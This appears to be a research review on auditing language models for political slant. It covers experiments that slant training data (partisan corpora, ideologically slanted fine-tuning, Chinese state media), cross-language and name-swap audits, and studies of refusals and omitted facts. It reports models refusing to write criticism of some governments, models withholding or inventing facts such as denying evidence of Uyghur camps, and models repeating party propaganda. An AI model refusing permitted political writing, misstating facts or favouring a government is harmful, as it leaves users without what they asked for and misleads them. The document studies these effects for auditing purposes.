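When researchers train a model on strongly one-sided text, its political scores usually move in the direction of the slant. But scores can also move by several points after training on mathematics or scientific summaries. No published experiment appears to have mixed a weak political slant into a corpus from the start of pretraining.

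Researchers have come closest to calibrating a political test by slanting a model's training data in a known direction and checking whether its score moves the same way. This is like calibrating a thermometer by checking its reading in water of a known temperature.

### Six partisan corpora

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They continued the pretraining of two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora: left, centre and right collections of news articles, and the same for Reddit posts. They sorted the news using AllSides' ratings of outlets' political leaning. For Reddit, they used lists of left-leaning and right-leaning forums, and took non-political forums as the centre. They also filtered out hateful posts, so any effect had to come from fairly ordinary writing.

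RoBERTa can only fill in missing words, so the researchers gave it each PCT statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probability of words such as "agree" and "support" with that of words such as "disagree" and "oppose". GPT-2 wrote short responses, which another model classified.

Left-leaning corpora generally moved the models toward the liberal left, and right-leaning ones toward the conservative right. Most of the shifts were small. These are the average changes for RoBERTa, in points on the 20-point scales:

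| Corpora | Social score | Economic score |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |

The left-leaning Reddit corpus had a much larger effect, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. By the weights that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed, a six-point shift is about the same as switching the answers to 13 of the 43 social statements from one extreme to the other. The partisan news moved the economic score by less, on average, than switching the answer to a single economic statement would.

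The averages may understate how far the scores moved. A six-point shift from one of the three Reddit corpora would make the average size of the shifts at least 2.00, but the reported average is 1.60. Feng and colleagues probably let shifts in opposite directions cancel out, so the news corpora may also have had larger effects than the table suggests.

Training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes did not push its scores to the extremes. Its economic score stayed near the centre, and its social score changed but didn't approach 10 or −10. If a score stops rising as the amount of slanted text increases, an auditor can't use it to work out how much of that text the model was trained on.

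Feng and colleagues also tested a subtler contrast by splitting each corpus at 20 January 2017, when Donald Trump became president. In most cases, the later text left the models further from the centre, which fits the growing polarisation of American politics. However, at least one later corpus was also larger, with 558,125 left-leaning Reddit posts compared with 237,525 in the earlier one. Unexpectedly, RoBERTa ended up further left on economics after training on the later right-leaning Reddit posts than after training on the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right. That is possible, but an auditor who didn't know what the corpus contained would have taken the score as a sign of left-leaning text.

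Finally, the researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation. On one hate speech dataset, all five had an overall accuracy between 88.3% and 88.8%, but the differences were clearer for particular target groups. The version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9% on hate speech against Black people, compared with 88.0% for the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news version scored lower, with 86.2% compared with 86.9%. Left-leaning versions were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN, and right-leaning versions did the opposite.

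The pattern had exceptions. For example, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. But the experiment shows that slanted pretraining can affect practical decisions in ways that neither overall accuracy nor a questionnaire reveals.

### Training on slanted answers

Most later experiments use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on prepared examples, usually questions with answers. For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues collected about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, such as immigration and race. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question and instructed it to convey the viewpoint subtly.

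Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers about a single topic. On the Political Compass Test (PCT), left-leaning answers moved both models toward the libertarian left, and right-leaning answers moved them toward the authoritarian right, whichever topic the answers covered. The models' free-text answers on other topics shifted too. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race.

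Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, investigated why a stance spreads in this way. They fine-tuned four newer models on the same dataset and scored the answers from −1 (left) to 1 (right). For each model trained on one topic, they calculated the typical change on the other five:

*R* = √[(1/5) Σ (*S*after − *S*before)²]

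Here *S* is the model's score on a topic it was not trained on. For Llama 3.1 8B, *R* ranged from 0.50 after right-leaning training on gender to 0.85 after right-leaning training on crime.

Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activity of left-trained and right-trained versions of each model. About 4% of the neurons they examined differed strongly on all six topics, and a smaller group differed only on particular ones. When they copied the activity of the first group from a right-trained model into the original model, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Freezing these neurons during fine-tuning lowered the average *R* for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of about a third. They give the reduction as about 20%, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21. Freezing randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spread.

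A model therefore seems to store part of its political lean in a form shared across many topics. This helps auditors, because a questionnaire can pick up slanted training on a subject it doesn't cover. But a score on tax questions doesn't show whether the slanted text was about taxes, crime or something else.

Both experiments probably overstate how easily ordinary documents would slant a model. Chen and colleagues developed their training questions from Pew survey items, so fine-tuning trained the models on almost exactly what political tests measure. The test prompts also asked for answers with a political leaning, and the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study could only label an answer left or right, so a slight preference can look like a firm position.

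### How fine a difference can the PCT resolve?

A calibrated test should also distinguish small differences from large ones. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three models to take each of five American political positions, training them on politicians' statements, party manifestos and other material. They then gave all the versions the PCT.

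| Positions compared | Difference in PCT score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive left and centre | 7.38 points | Far below 0.001 |
| Conservative right and mainstream right | 1.88 points | 0.17 |
| Progressive left and mainstream left | 1.03 points | 0.52 |

The test easily separated distant positions but not neighbouring ones. This may be partly because the experiment was small: with only three base models, a real difference of one or two points could fail to reach significance. Even so, each version had trained on thousands of openly political examples, and a slant in ordinary articles would probably move a model less.

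### Scores that move without political text

Any further training might change a score, so a calibration also needs a comparison with training on non-political data. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on eight datasets, a political and a non-political one for each of four tasks. For question answering, for example, they used political question-and-answer sessions and mathematics problems. They tested the original and fine-tuned models with ten prompts and several text-generation settings, producing 2,693 sets of PCT scores.

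Their results for individual models include 32 comparisons for each kind of data (four models, four tasks and two axes). Non-political data changed the score significantly in 26 of its 32 comparisons, and political data in 24. Llama 3's economic score moved by 3.20 points after training on mathematics and by only 0.40 after training on political questions.

Kamal and colleagues conclude that the political content of the data made no difference. People don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulae, they argue, so the result casts doubt on the test's validity. But counting significant changes treats a shift of half a point like a shift of four. The sizes of the economic shifts, ignoring direction, tell a more complicated story:

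| Fine-tuning data | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 3 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Political news articles | 1.49 | 2.43 | 0.27 | 3.29 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 4.28 |
| Summaries of political news | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 2.36 |
| General conversations | 0.69 | 2.17 | 0.43 | 3.93 |
| Political conversations | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 2.19 |

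Fine-tuning on political news articles shifted every model's score more than fine-tuning on film reviews did, but general conversations shifted every score more than political conversations did. Content seems to matter in some cases, and other features of the training matter too. For example, fine-tuning may change how a model tends to choose among the answer options, which can shift its score regardless of the statements' content.

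The political datasets were not slanted in one direction, so this study can't show whether scores follow a slant. It does suggest that scores can move for reasons other than the politics of the training text, so nobody could attribute a shift of one or two points to those politics without a control.

Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, found a similar problem with data only indirectly linked to politics. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 2.5 32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states, with about 100 examples each. He expected the Southern version to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal, but both changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

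Some individual ratings changed a lot. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, but both new versions occasionally gave a 1. When Terry asked for an explanation, one version's reply was that marriage equality is a basic human right. He suggests that the training may only have taught the models to state opinions, or made them less coherent. Either would change a political score without giving the model a consistent political view.

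The remedy is to compare a model trained on slanted text with one trained in the same way on balanced text:

Effect of slant = *S*slanted − *S*balanced

Suppose a model has an economic score of −2.0. It scores −1.2 after training on balanced articles, or −0.6 after training on the same number of right-leaning articles instead. The slant moved the score by 0.6 points, the difference between the two trained versions. Comparing the right-leaning version with the original model would give 1.4 points, but that includes 0.8 points from the additional training.

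Two training runs on identical data can also end with different scores, so researchers need to repeat each run. Kamal and colleagues compared the quality of the models' summaries across three runs with different random seeds, but not the models' PCT scores.

### A large change that a survey barely registers

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers to 200 economics questions, with the balanced version as a control. The answers were factually defensible, written in dry academic prose, and passed moderation filters. The slanted versions moved the model in the expected direction on unrelated topics such as criminal justice and the environment. The balanced version also moved it to the right, which confirms that the original model is a poor neutral baseline.

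They then tested the models on OpinionQA, a survey dataset built by Santurkar and colleagues. The original model's partisan score was +0.05, where a higher number is further left. The score fell to +0.01 after right-leaning training and rose to +0.07 after left-leaning training, so both changes were in the expected direction but slight.

Graham and colleagues also asked the models open questions about various social groups, without hinting at an answer, and the results were very different from the survey's. A judge model found extreme content in 28% of the right-trained model's answers and in none of the original model's. In one answer, the right-trained model attributed racial disparities mainly to differences in skills and preferences instead of discrimination. The 28% isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers asked only eight such questions and chose them to look for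 extreme views. But an auditor who relied on the survey would have had little reason to investigate further.

The gap may exist because a survey averages over hundreds of questions, most of which don't touch on the subjects where the model changed most. The answer format is probably not the main reason, because a forced-choice version of the researchers' own questions also showed the broad shifts.

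This experiment also comes closer than most to testing an accidental slant, because a company could plausibly use two of its datasets without any political purpose. Training on 62 practical business and finance questions had about three quarters as much effect as training on the academic economics answers. Training on 50 workplace advice questions, with answers that focused on structural causes and the affected employee, moved the model left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics data did.

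### From a strong slant to a weak one

To judge whether a test would detect a weak slant, researchers need to know how the score changes as the share of slanted text in the training data rises. Chen and colleagues provide a few data points. They trained Llama 2 7B on 100, 500 or 1,000 slanted answers about gender and sexuality, then scored its free-text answers on other topics from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

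After training on 100 left-leaning answers, the model's scores on the economy and race were already close to −1, and 400 more answers changed them little. On immigration, where the model started fairly neutral, 100 left-leaning answers moved the score to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect. Taking a tenth of the effect of 1,000 answers would therefore underestimate the effect of 100 in some cases and overestimate it in others.

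Chen and colleagues also diluted 1,000 slanted answers with up to 52,000 general-purpose examples. The slanted answers still moved the model substantially when they made up about 2% of the mixture. Because the number of slanted answers stayed at 1,000, this shows that their effect survives dilution, but it doesn't show that fewer answers would be enough. The general-purpose examples alone also moved the model to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed their economics data with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-leaning version kept about half of its effect and still shifted in all ten political categories they tested. The right-leaning version kept a significant shift in only two.

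These results all come from fine-tuning, which happens at the end of training, so there is little or no later training data that might counteract it. Feng and colleagues used continued pretraining, and Waight and colleagues did the same with Chinese state media. This method trains on ordinary documents, so it resembles the original pretraining more closely. It still differs from giving a source more weight from the start, and several of the differences affect the score.

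The most obvious difference is how concentrated the slanted text is. Feng and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a left-leaning Reddit corpus of about 35 million tokens, repeating it up to 20 times with no opposing text in between. In the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's pretraining, the same corpus would make up about 0.0006%, or 0.012% if the developers repeated it 20 times. In the first section's example of an invented country, the model is also trained on critical articles alongside the sympathetic ones. Text probably has more influence when a model is trained on it last and without opposing text than when the same text is scattered through a long training run.

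An experiment that only adds partisan text could underestimate the effect of missing text. Continued pretraining adds documents to a model already trained on many others, and it can't remove what the model learned from them. A model whose corpus lacked critical newspapers from the start may never learn what they reported.

Model size also affects how far scores move, though the evidence is limited. RoBERTa and GPT-2 are thousands of times smaller than today's leading models. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted larger models more easily. In Graham and colleagues' study, the right-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1 by 0.19 points but Gemma 3 12B by only 0.04. Nobody has shown that the same holds for a slant in the pretraining corpus, where a larger model also has far more competing text to learn from.

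Finally, Feng and colleagues tested their models without post-training. Post-training could weaken, hide or replace any lean the corpus produced. *It's the humans, not the data* concludes that geopolitical bias enters during post-training, but Ceron and colleagues found that base models' stances already correlate with those in their training data. Neither study altered the training data to test its effect.

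In a direct experiment, researchers would train several copies of a model from scratch on corpora that differed only in the ratio of pro-government to critical text, for example 1:1, 1.5:1, 2.6:1 and 5:1. They would repeat each run with different random seeds, give every copy the same post-training, and test each copy before and after post-training. This would be prohibitively expensive for a leading model, but tests on small models would at least show whether the score rises steadily with the ratio or stays flat until the slant is severe.

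## Would favouritism toward a party or state show up?

A general political questionnaire would probably miss favouritism toward a particular party or state, because its statements don't mention any. Researchers can detect strong favouritism by asking a model about a named government, and they have documented it most thoroughly for China. Their methods work less well for parties that share a language. A model can also favour a government by refusing to answer or leaving out facts.

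### What the Political Compass doesn't ask

The 62 PCT statements, which Röttger and colleagues list in full, mostly concern general principles on subjects such as taxation, punishment, religion and sex. None names a party, a country or a politician. The two that come closest to testing loyalty are "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong" and a statement that one-party states have the advantage of avoiding arguments that delay progress.

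Neither statement would reveal much about a model's loyalties. A model has no country, so it is unclear which country its answer to the first statement refers to. A model that favours the governing party of a democracy has no reason to approve of one-party states. Even if slanted training changed one of these answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the social score would move by only about half a point, based on the average weight that Debevc and colleagues reconstructed. Changing the language of the prompt often moves the score at least as much.

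Two models could therefore give the same answers to all 62 statements and still treat a government differently. If a user asked about a recession in the invented country from the first section, one model might blame the finance minister and the other the price of oil. Voting advice applications match a model to named parties, but they compare only policy positions.

A targeted probe names the government or leader in the question. Waight and colleagues asked about political leaders, institutions and systems, with questions like "Is China an autocracy?" and "Was Jiang Zemin an autocrat?" They collected two answers to the same question, from different models or in different languages, and had a judge decide which reflected more positively on the country, instead of placing the answers on an axis. The favourability win rate is the share of pairs that one side wins, so 50% means no consistent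 difference.

This measure can detect slight differences in tone because the judge has to choose even when the two answers are close. For the same reason, it doesn't show how large the differences are. A model that added one flattering adjective to every answer could win 100% of the pairs.

### Chinese state media in the training data

The six studies that Waight and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026 are the most complete attempt to trace a government's influence from its media to a model's answers. In the first, they searched an open training corpus for state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state scripts or curates. After removing duplicates, they had about 423,000 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts. They also had nearly 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

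They compared these articles with the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a corpus made from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 by how much their five-word sequences overlapped, and counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of the pairs involved copying, and the other 94.8%.

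About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. The same method found only a twelfth as many matches for Chinese Wikipedia, though the two sets of source texts were similar in size. The match rate was much higher among documents that mentioned Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so excluding those sites would not have removed most of the material.

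Commercial developers keep their training data secret, so the second study looked for traces of the same writing in the models. The researchers picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially characteristic of state-coordinated media. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase and compared their continuations with the original endings. The models closely reproduced the endings of between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and did so at least as often as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the material, because models mainly memorise text they encounter repeatedly, but it doesn't show that the material changed the models' answers about politics.

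### What happened when a model trained on it

For the third study, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. They used three sets of documents, so that they could separate the effect of government scripts from the effect of Chinese text in general:

- news articles that the government had scripted
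- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length
- ordinary Chinese web documents of similar length, without any that matched state-coordinated media

The researchers saved a copy of each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave all the copies the same English post-training. They asked the copies 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from a version of Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. The model retrained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time.

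The answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show how far the models moved.

| Additional training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds the power |
| 64,000 ordinary web documents | Yes, the Communist Party leads the government |
| 64,000 unscripted articles from state-controlled media | No, it has a hybrid system |
| 64,000 scripted articles | No, it is a democracy |

All three sets made the model more favourable to China. The scripted articles had the largest effect, followed by the other state-controlled news and then the ordinary web documents. Some of the change came from training on Chinese text of any kind, so the figure of almost 80% overstates the effect of the scripts. Comparing the scripted and unscripted news is more informative because the two sets covered similar topics in the same years.

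It is unclear why ordinary Chinese text had this effect. Some Chinese writers may view their government more favourably than most English-language writers do. Censorship may also have removed criticism from the ordinary documents used as controls. In that case the controls were slanted too, and comparing the scripted articles with them would understate the total effect of state control. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures almost none of the state's indirect influence.

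The experiment shows that a concentrated dose of state media can change a model's answers about a government. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a subtle slant in the training data because, as in the other experiments with continued pretraining, the model was trained on the slanted text last, with no opposing text mixed in. The smallest amount Waight and colleagues tested was 6,400 articles, and Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text about politics that might have counteracted them.

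Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, consistently repeats the same phrases, and writes in a language that is uncommon in the corpus and used mostly in one country. Scripted news is unusually consistent in its phrasing. The sympathetic articles in the invented country came from many independent writers, so they would probably have less influence than the same number of scripted ones.

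### Asking the same model in two languages

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model on different data, but they can ask it the same question in two languages. A model tends to draw more on text in the language of the prompt, so if Chinese state media influenced it, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Comparing the two answers cancels out any tendency that affects both languages equally.

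In the fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in both languages, then translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in the same language without knowing which answer was the original. On 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. On 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, which is no different from guessing. The Chinese answers were therefore more favourable about China in particular, rather than about everything.

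The researchers also used language models as judges, with a separate set of 828 questions about six countries. The answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to China in these shares of comparisons:

| Model | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

For both companies, the larger model showed a wider gap between languages. Chinese prompts produced no clear preference on questions about the United States and Britain, but on questions about Russia and North Korea, the answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons, depending on the model and country. Friendly coverage of those governments in Chinese media could explain this. The judge models made some mistakes, but the results changed little when the researchers corrected for these mistakes using a sample of human labels.

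The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions from real users, to check that the pattern wasn't limited to questions written by researchers. It took 822 prompts that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese. Half of the requests about Chinese politics in the researchers' sample asked ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay or a document for work, and 30% asked for information or an opinion.

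The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Each country's media should therefore account for much of the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with each country's press freedom score. The models' answers tended to be more favourable to the government in the national language than in English where the press was less free, but about the same or slightly less favourable where it was freest.

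This result is a correlation, and countries with less press freedom differ from others in many ways. For example, their languages may have less training text, and a model might write blander answers in a language it handles poorly. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, which makes a general effect of the language less likely. The original result also held for nearly all the models when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison instead of English.

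Most of these audits used models from 2023 and 2024. On their project website, Waight and colleagues have since repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English, and the 37-country audit with newer models. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, the results held for the latest models available when the paper appeared.

Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies could have another explanation, and base their conclusion on how well the six fit together. They do not know how closely their retraining resembles how companies train their models, and no one can compare a commercial model with a version trained without state media. They also do not claim that companies intended to favour any government.

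### What a difference between languages can and cannot show

A model's answers can differ between languages for reasons other than state media. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) had four models write on 30 issues concerning China and 30 concerning the United States, using 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese. A judge model labelled each text on IssueBench's five-point scale and counted refusals separately.

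The balance is the share of supportive texts minus the share of critical ones, calculated from their results. The table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell when the prompts were in Chinese instead of English.

| Model | Issues concerning China | Issues concerning the US |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +35.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.2 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +41.2 | −8.1 |
| Qwen 3 | +42.5 | −10.3 |

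When answering in Chinese, the two American models became somewhat more positive about both China and the United States. Part of their shift on China may therefore reflect a more positive style in Chinese, although that shift was much larger than the one on the United States. The two Chinese models became more critical of the United States. This fits favouritism toward China, because many of the American issues involved disputes between the two countries, such as US policy on Taiwan. Those disputes also make the United States a poor neutral control. An auditor would learn more by also asking about countries with no stake in the rivalry.

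Lim and Röttger also compared the effects of the prompt's language and the model's country of origin. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical. Language had a slightly larger effect overall (0.066 compared with 0.056), especially on issues concerning China. For example, when GPT-4o-mini wrote about Xi Jinping's approach to governance, its texts were mostly neutral in English and mostly supportive in Chinese. The researchers suggest that differences in training text may explain this, but could not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

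An auditor who compares languages will also miss favouritism that is equally strong in both. Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China on 99% of the questions, in both Chinese and English. An auditor who compared only DeepSeek's answers in the two languages would have missed much of this favouritism. In *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025), a Korean model consistently took South Korea's side in disputes with its neighbours, even when the prompts were in other languages.

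Other models show favouritism mainly in one language. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests whether models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In late 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had earlier reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones on one set of questions.

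These tests are direct, but they can detect only the allegiance they were designed to find. A model that repeated misleading claims by the US government would not score any higher on them. The US Commerce Department announced the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", so a comparable test of American narratives would be a useful addition.

Comparing languages is least useful for detecting favouritism toward a party. Most writing by and about both Democrats and Republicans is in English, so no language has text that comes mainly from one party. Switching to Chinese might change the model's view of American politics as a whole, but it would not show which party the English text favoured. For the same reason, the 37-country audit excludes countries such as Mexico and Egypt, whose main languages are spoken in many other countries.

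The method could still help in the invented country if the country had its own language. The auditor would ask about both the government and the opposition in that language and in English. If the model were kinder to the government and harsher toward the opposition in the national language than in English, the local text would be a plausible cause. If it were kinder to both, the auditor would have found a general preference for the country or a more positive style.

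### Swapping the names

An auditor can test for party favouritism in a single language by changing only the name in a prompt. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this for parties and leaders in the United States and India in *Beyond Western Politics*. They gave six models pairs of nearly identical sentences that praised or criticised two political actors, and asked which sentence was more plausible. They also reversed the order of the names to correct for position bias.

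With sentences of praise about the American parties, the models chose the Democrats 600 times and the Republicans 48 times. With criticism, they chose the Republicans 580 times and the Democrats 43 times. A party can also attract more choices simply because it is better known. India's governing party, the BJP, received both the most positive and the most negative choices. Subtracting one rate from the other separates favouritism from familiarity:

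Favouritism = P(chosen for praise) − P(chosen for criticism)

The Democrats score 600/648 − 43/623, or about 93% − 7% = 86 percentage points. If a model chose a party for 70% of the praise and 70% of the criticism, that party would score 0.

A score of 86 points shows a very consistent preference but not necessarily a strong one, because forced choices can exaggerate a slight lean. The question was also about plausibility, so the models may have chosen whichever sentence was more like their training data. The test is therefore more useful for finding associations that a model learned from that data than for predicting how it would write about either party.

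Swapping names can also show how much of a judgment depends on them. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave models disputes between pairs of countries, then repeated the test with the countries' names swapped. When prompted in French to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini sided with China in every dispute with Britain. After the swap, its choices split 47% to 53%, so about half followed the name and half followed the content of the dispute.

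To separate favouritism from political orientation, an auditor can adapt Barber and Pope's experiment with American voters and attribute the same policy to different parties. Suppose a model assesses two proposals in the invented country, and a judge scores each assessment from −1 (critical) to +1 (supportive). These scores are invented:

| Proposal | From the government | From the opposition |
|---|---|---|
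| Raise the minimum wage | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Lower the minimum wage | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The model's preference for raising the minimum wage is 0.9 points, whichever party proposes it. This is its political orientation, which a questionnaire could detect. The model also scores each proposal 0.2 points higher when it comes from the government, but a questionnaire that never names a party would miss this difference.

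The name swap is most convincing when the name carries no relevant information. If the opposition has broken several promises about wages, a model might reasonably rate its proposal as less credible. An auditor can avoid this by asking about an invented event, such as a minister who failed to declare a gift, and changing only the minister's party. But if the prompt supplies all the facts, the auditor can't see which real facts the model would leave out. To test for that, the auditor has to ask about real events, which are never exactly equivalent for two parties.

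### Refusals and missing facts

All these methods compare answers, so they can miss favouritism in what a model refuses to answer. Suppose an auditor asks a model for 50 articles criticising the government and 50 criticising the opposition. The model writes 30 of the first group and 45 of the second, refuses the rest, and is equally harsh in all the articles it writes. An average score for the completed articles would show no favouritism, even though the model refused more often to criticise the government. Waight and colleagues excluded refusals from their test with real users' questions, which affected only 37 observations, but in other tests refusals could be the main sign of favouritism.

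For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, asked ten commercial models for material that criticised governments and leaders, such as protest flyers and poems. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. In one example from AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles, but declined to write one about the leader of China, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia.

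This unequal treatment isn't necessarily allegiance, since Claude is unlikely to be loyal to all three governments. Its developers may have trained it to be cautious where criticism is illegal or could endanger the user, or it may have learned from its training data that such criticism is unusual. Whatever the cause, the refusals matter to users because critics of these governments don't get the pamphlets they ask for.

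Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, examined both refusals and missing information. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally in 100 separate conversations per model. They chose topics that the Chinese government had censored on social media or Wikipedia, or that appeared in Human Rights Watch reports. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. These are the results for questions in Chinese:

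| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| Models from outside China | 0–3% | 6–10% |

BaiChuan refused most of the questions, but an auditor who measured only accuracy would have found it much like the foreign models. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

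The inaccurate answers took three forms. Some rejected the question, as when a model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others avoided the subject. One answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet according to law and left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Still others made up facts, as when a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. A judge looking for support or opposition might label this last answer neutral because it contains no opinion about the government.

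Avoidance is still common in recent models. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) describes a September 2026 test by the German company Aleph Alpha on 967 sensitive topics. Models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17% to 41% of cases. In the rest, they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer. Of these three responses, only repeating doctrine gives an auditor a clear political position to score.

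Refusals are probably better evidence of post-training or content filters than of a slanted corpus. In Pan and Xu's study, models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with an influence from Chinese text. But the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. China requires developers to restrict political content, and ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, dated from before those rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. They add that decades of censorship have removed information from the Chinese web, so a model may fail to mention an event because its corpus hardly covered it.

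A model's silence therefore doesn't show whether it lacks the information. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which other developers built from it, said the evidence showed China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". The original model may have known this and withheld it, but the second could also have learned it from additional training data.

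An auditor could check for missing facts by listing well-documented successes and scandals for each party, matched as closely as possible by how widely the press covered them. The auditor would ask the model for a general account of each party, note which facts it left out, and then ask about each of those directly. If the model could describe the government's scandals when asked but usually left them out of the general account, the problem would be how it selects facts. If it could describe the opposition's scandals but not the government's, missing text in the corpus would be a more likely explanation, especially if the base model had the same gap.

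## How small a tilt could an audit detect, and could it name the cause?

An audit with one or two hundred questions can detect strong favouritism toward a party or state, but it will usually miss a slight tilt. Even a clear result doesn't show whether the tilt came from the training corpus.

### How many questions a small tilt takes

Suppose an auditor in the invented country asks a model 144 questions about the government, and a judge decides whether each answer is more favourable to the government than a second model's. If the two models are equally favourable, the favourability win rate should be about 50% but will vary by chance, like the share of heads in 144 coin tosses. Its standard error, or typical chance deviation, is 0.5/√144, or about 4.2 points.

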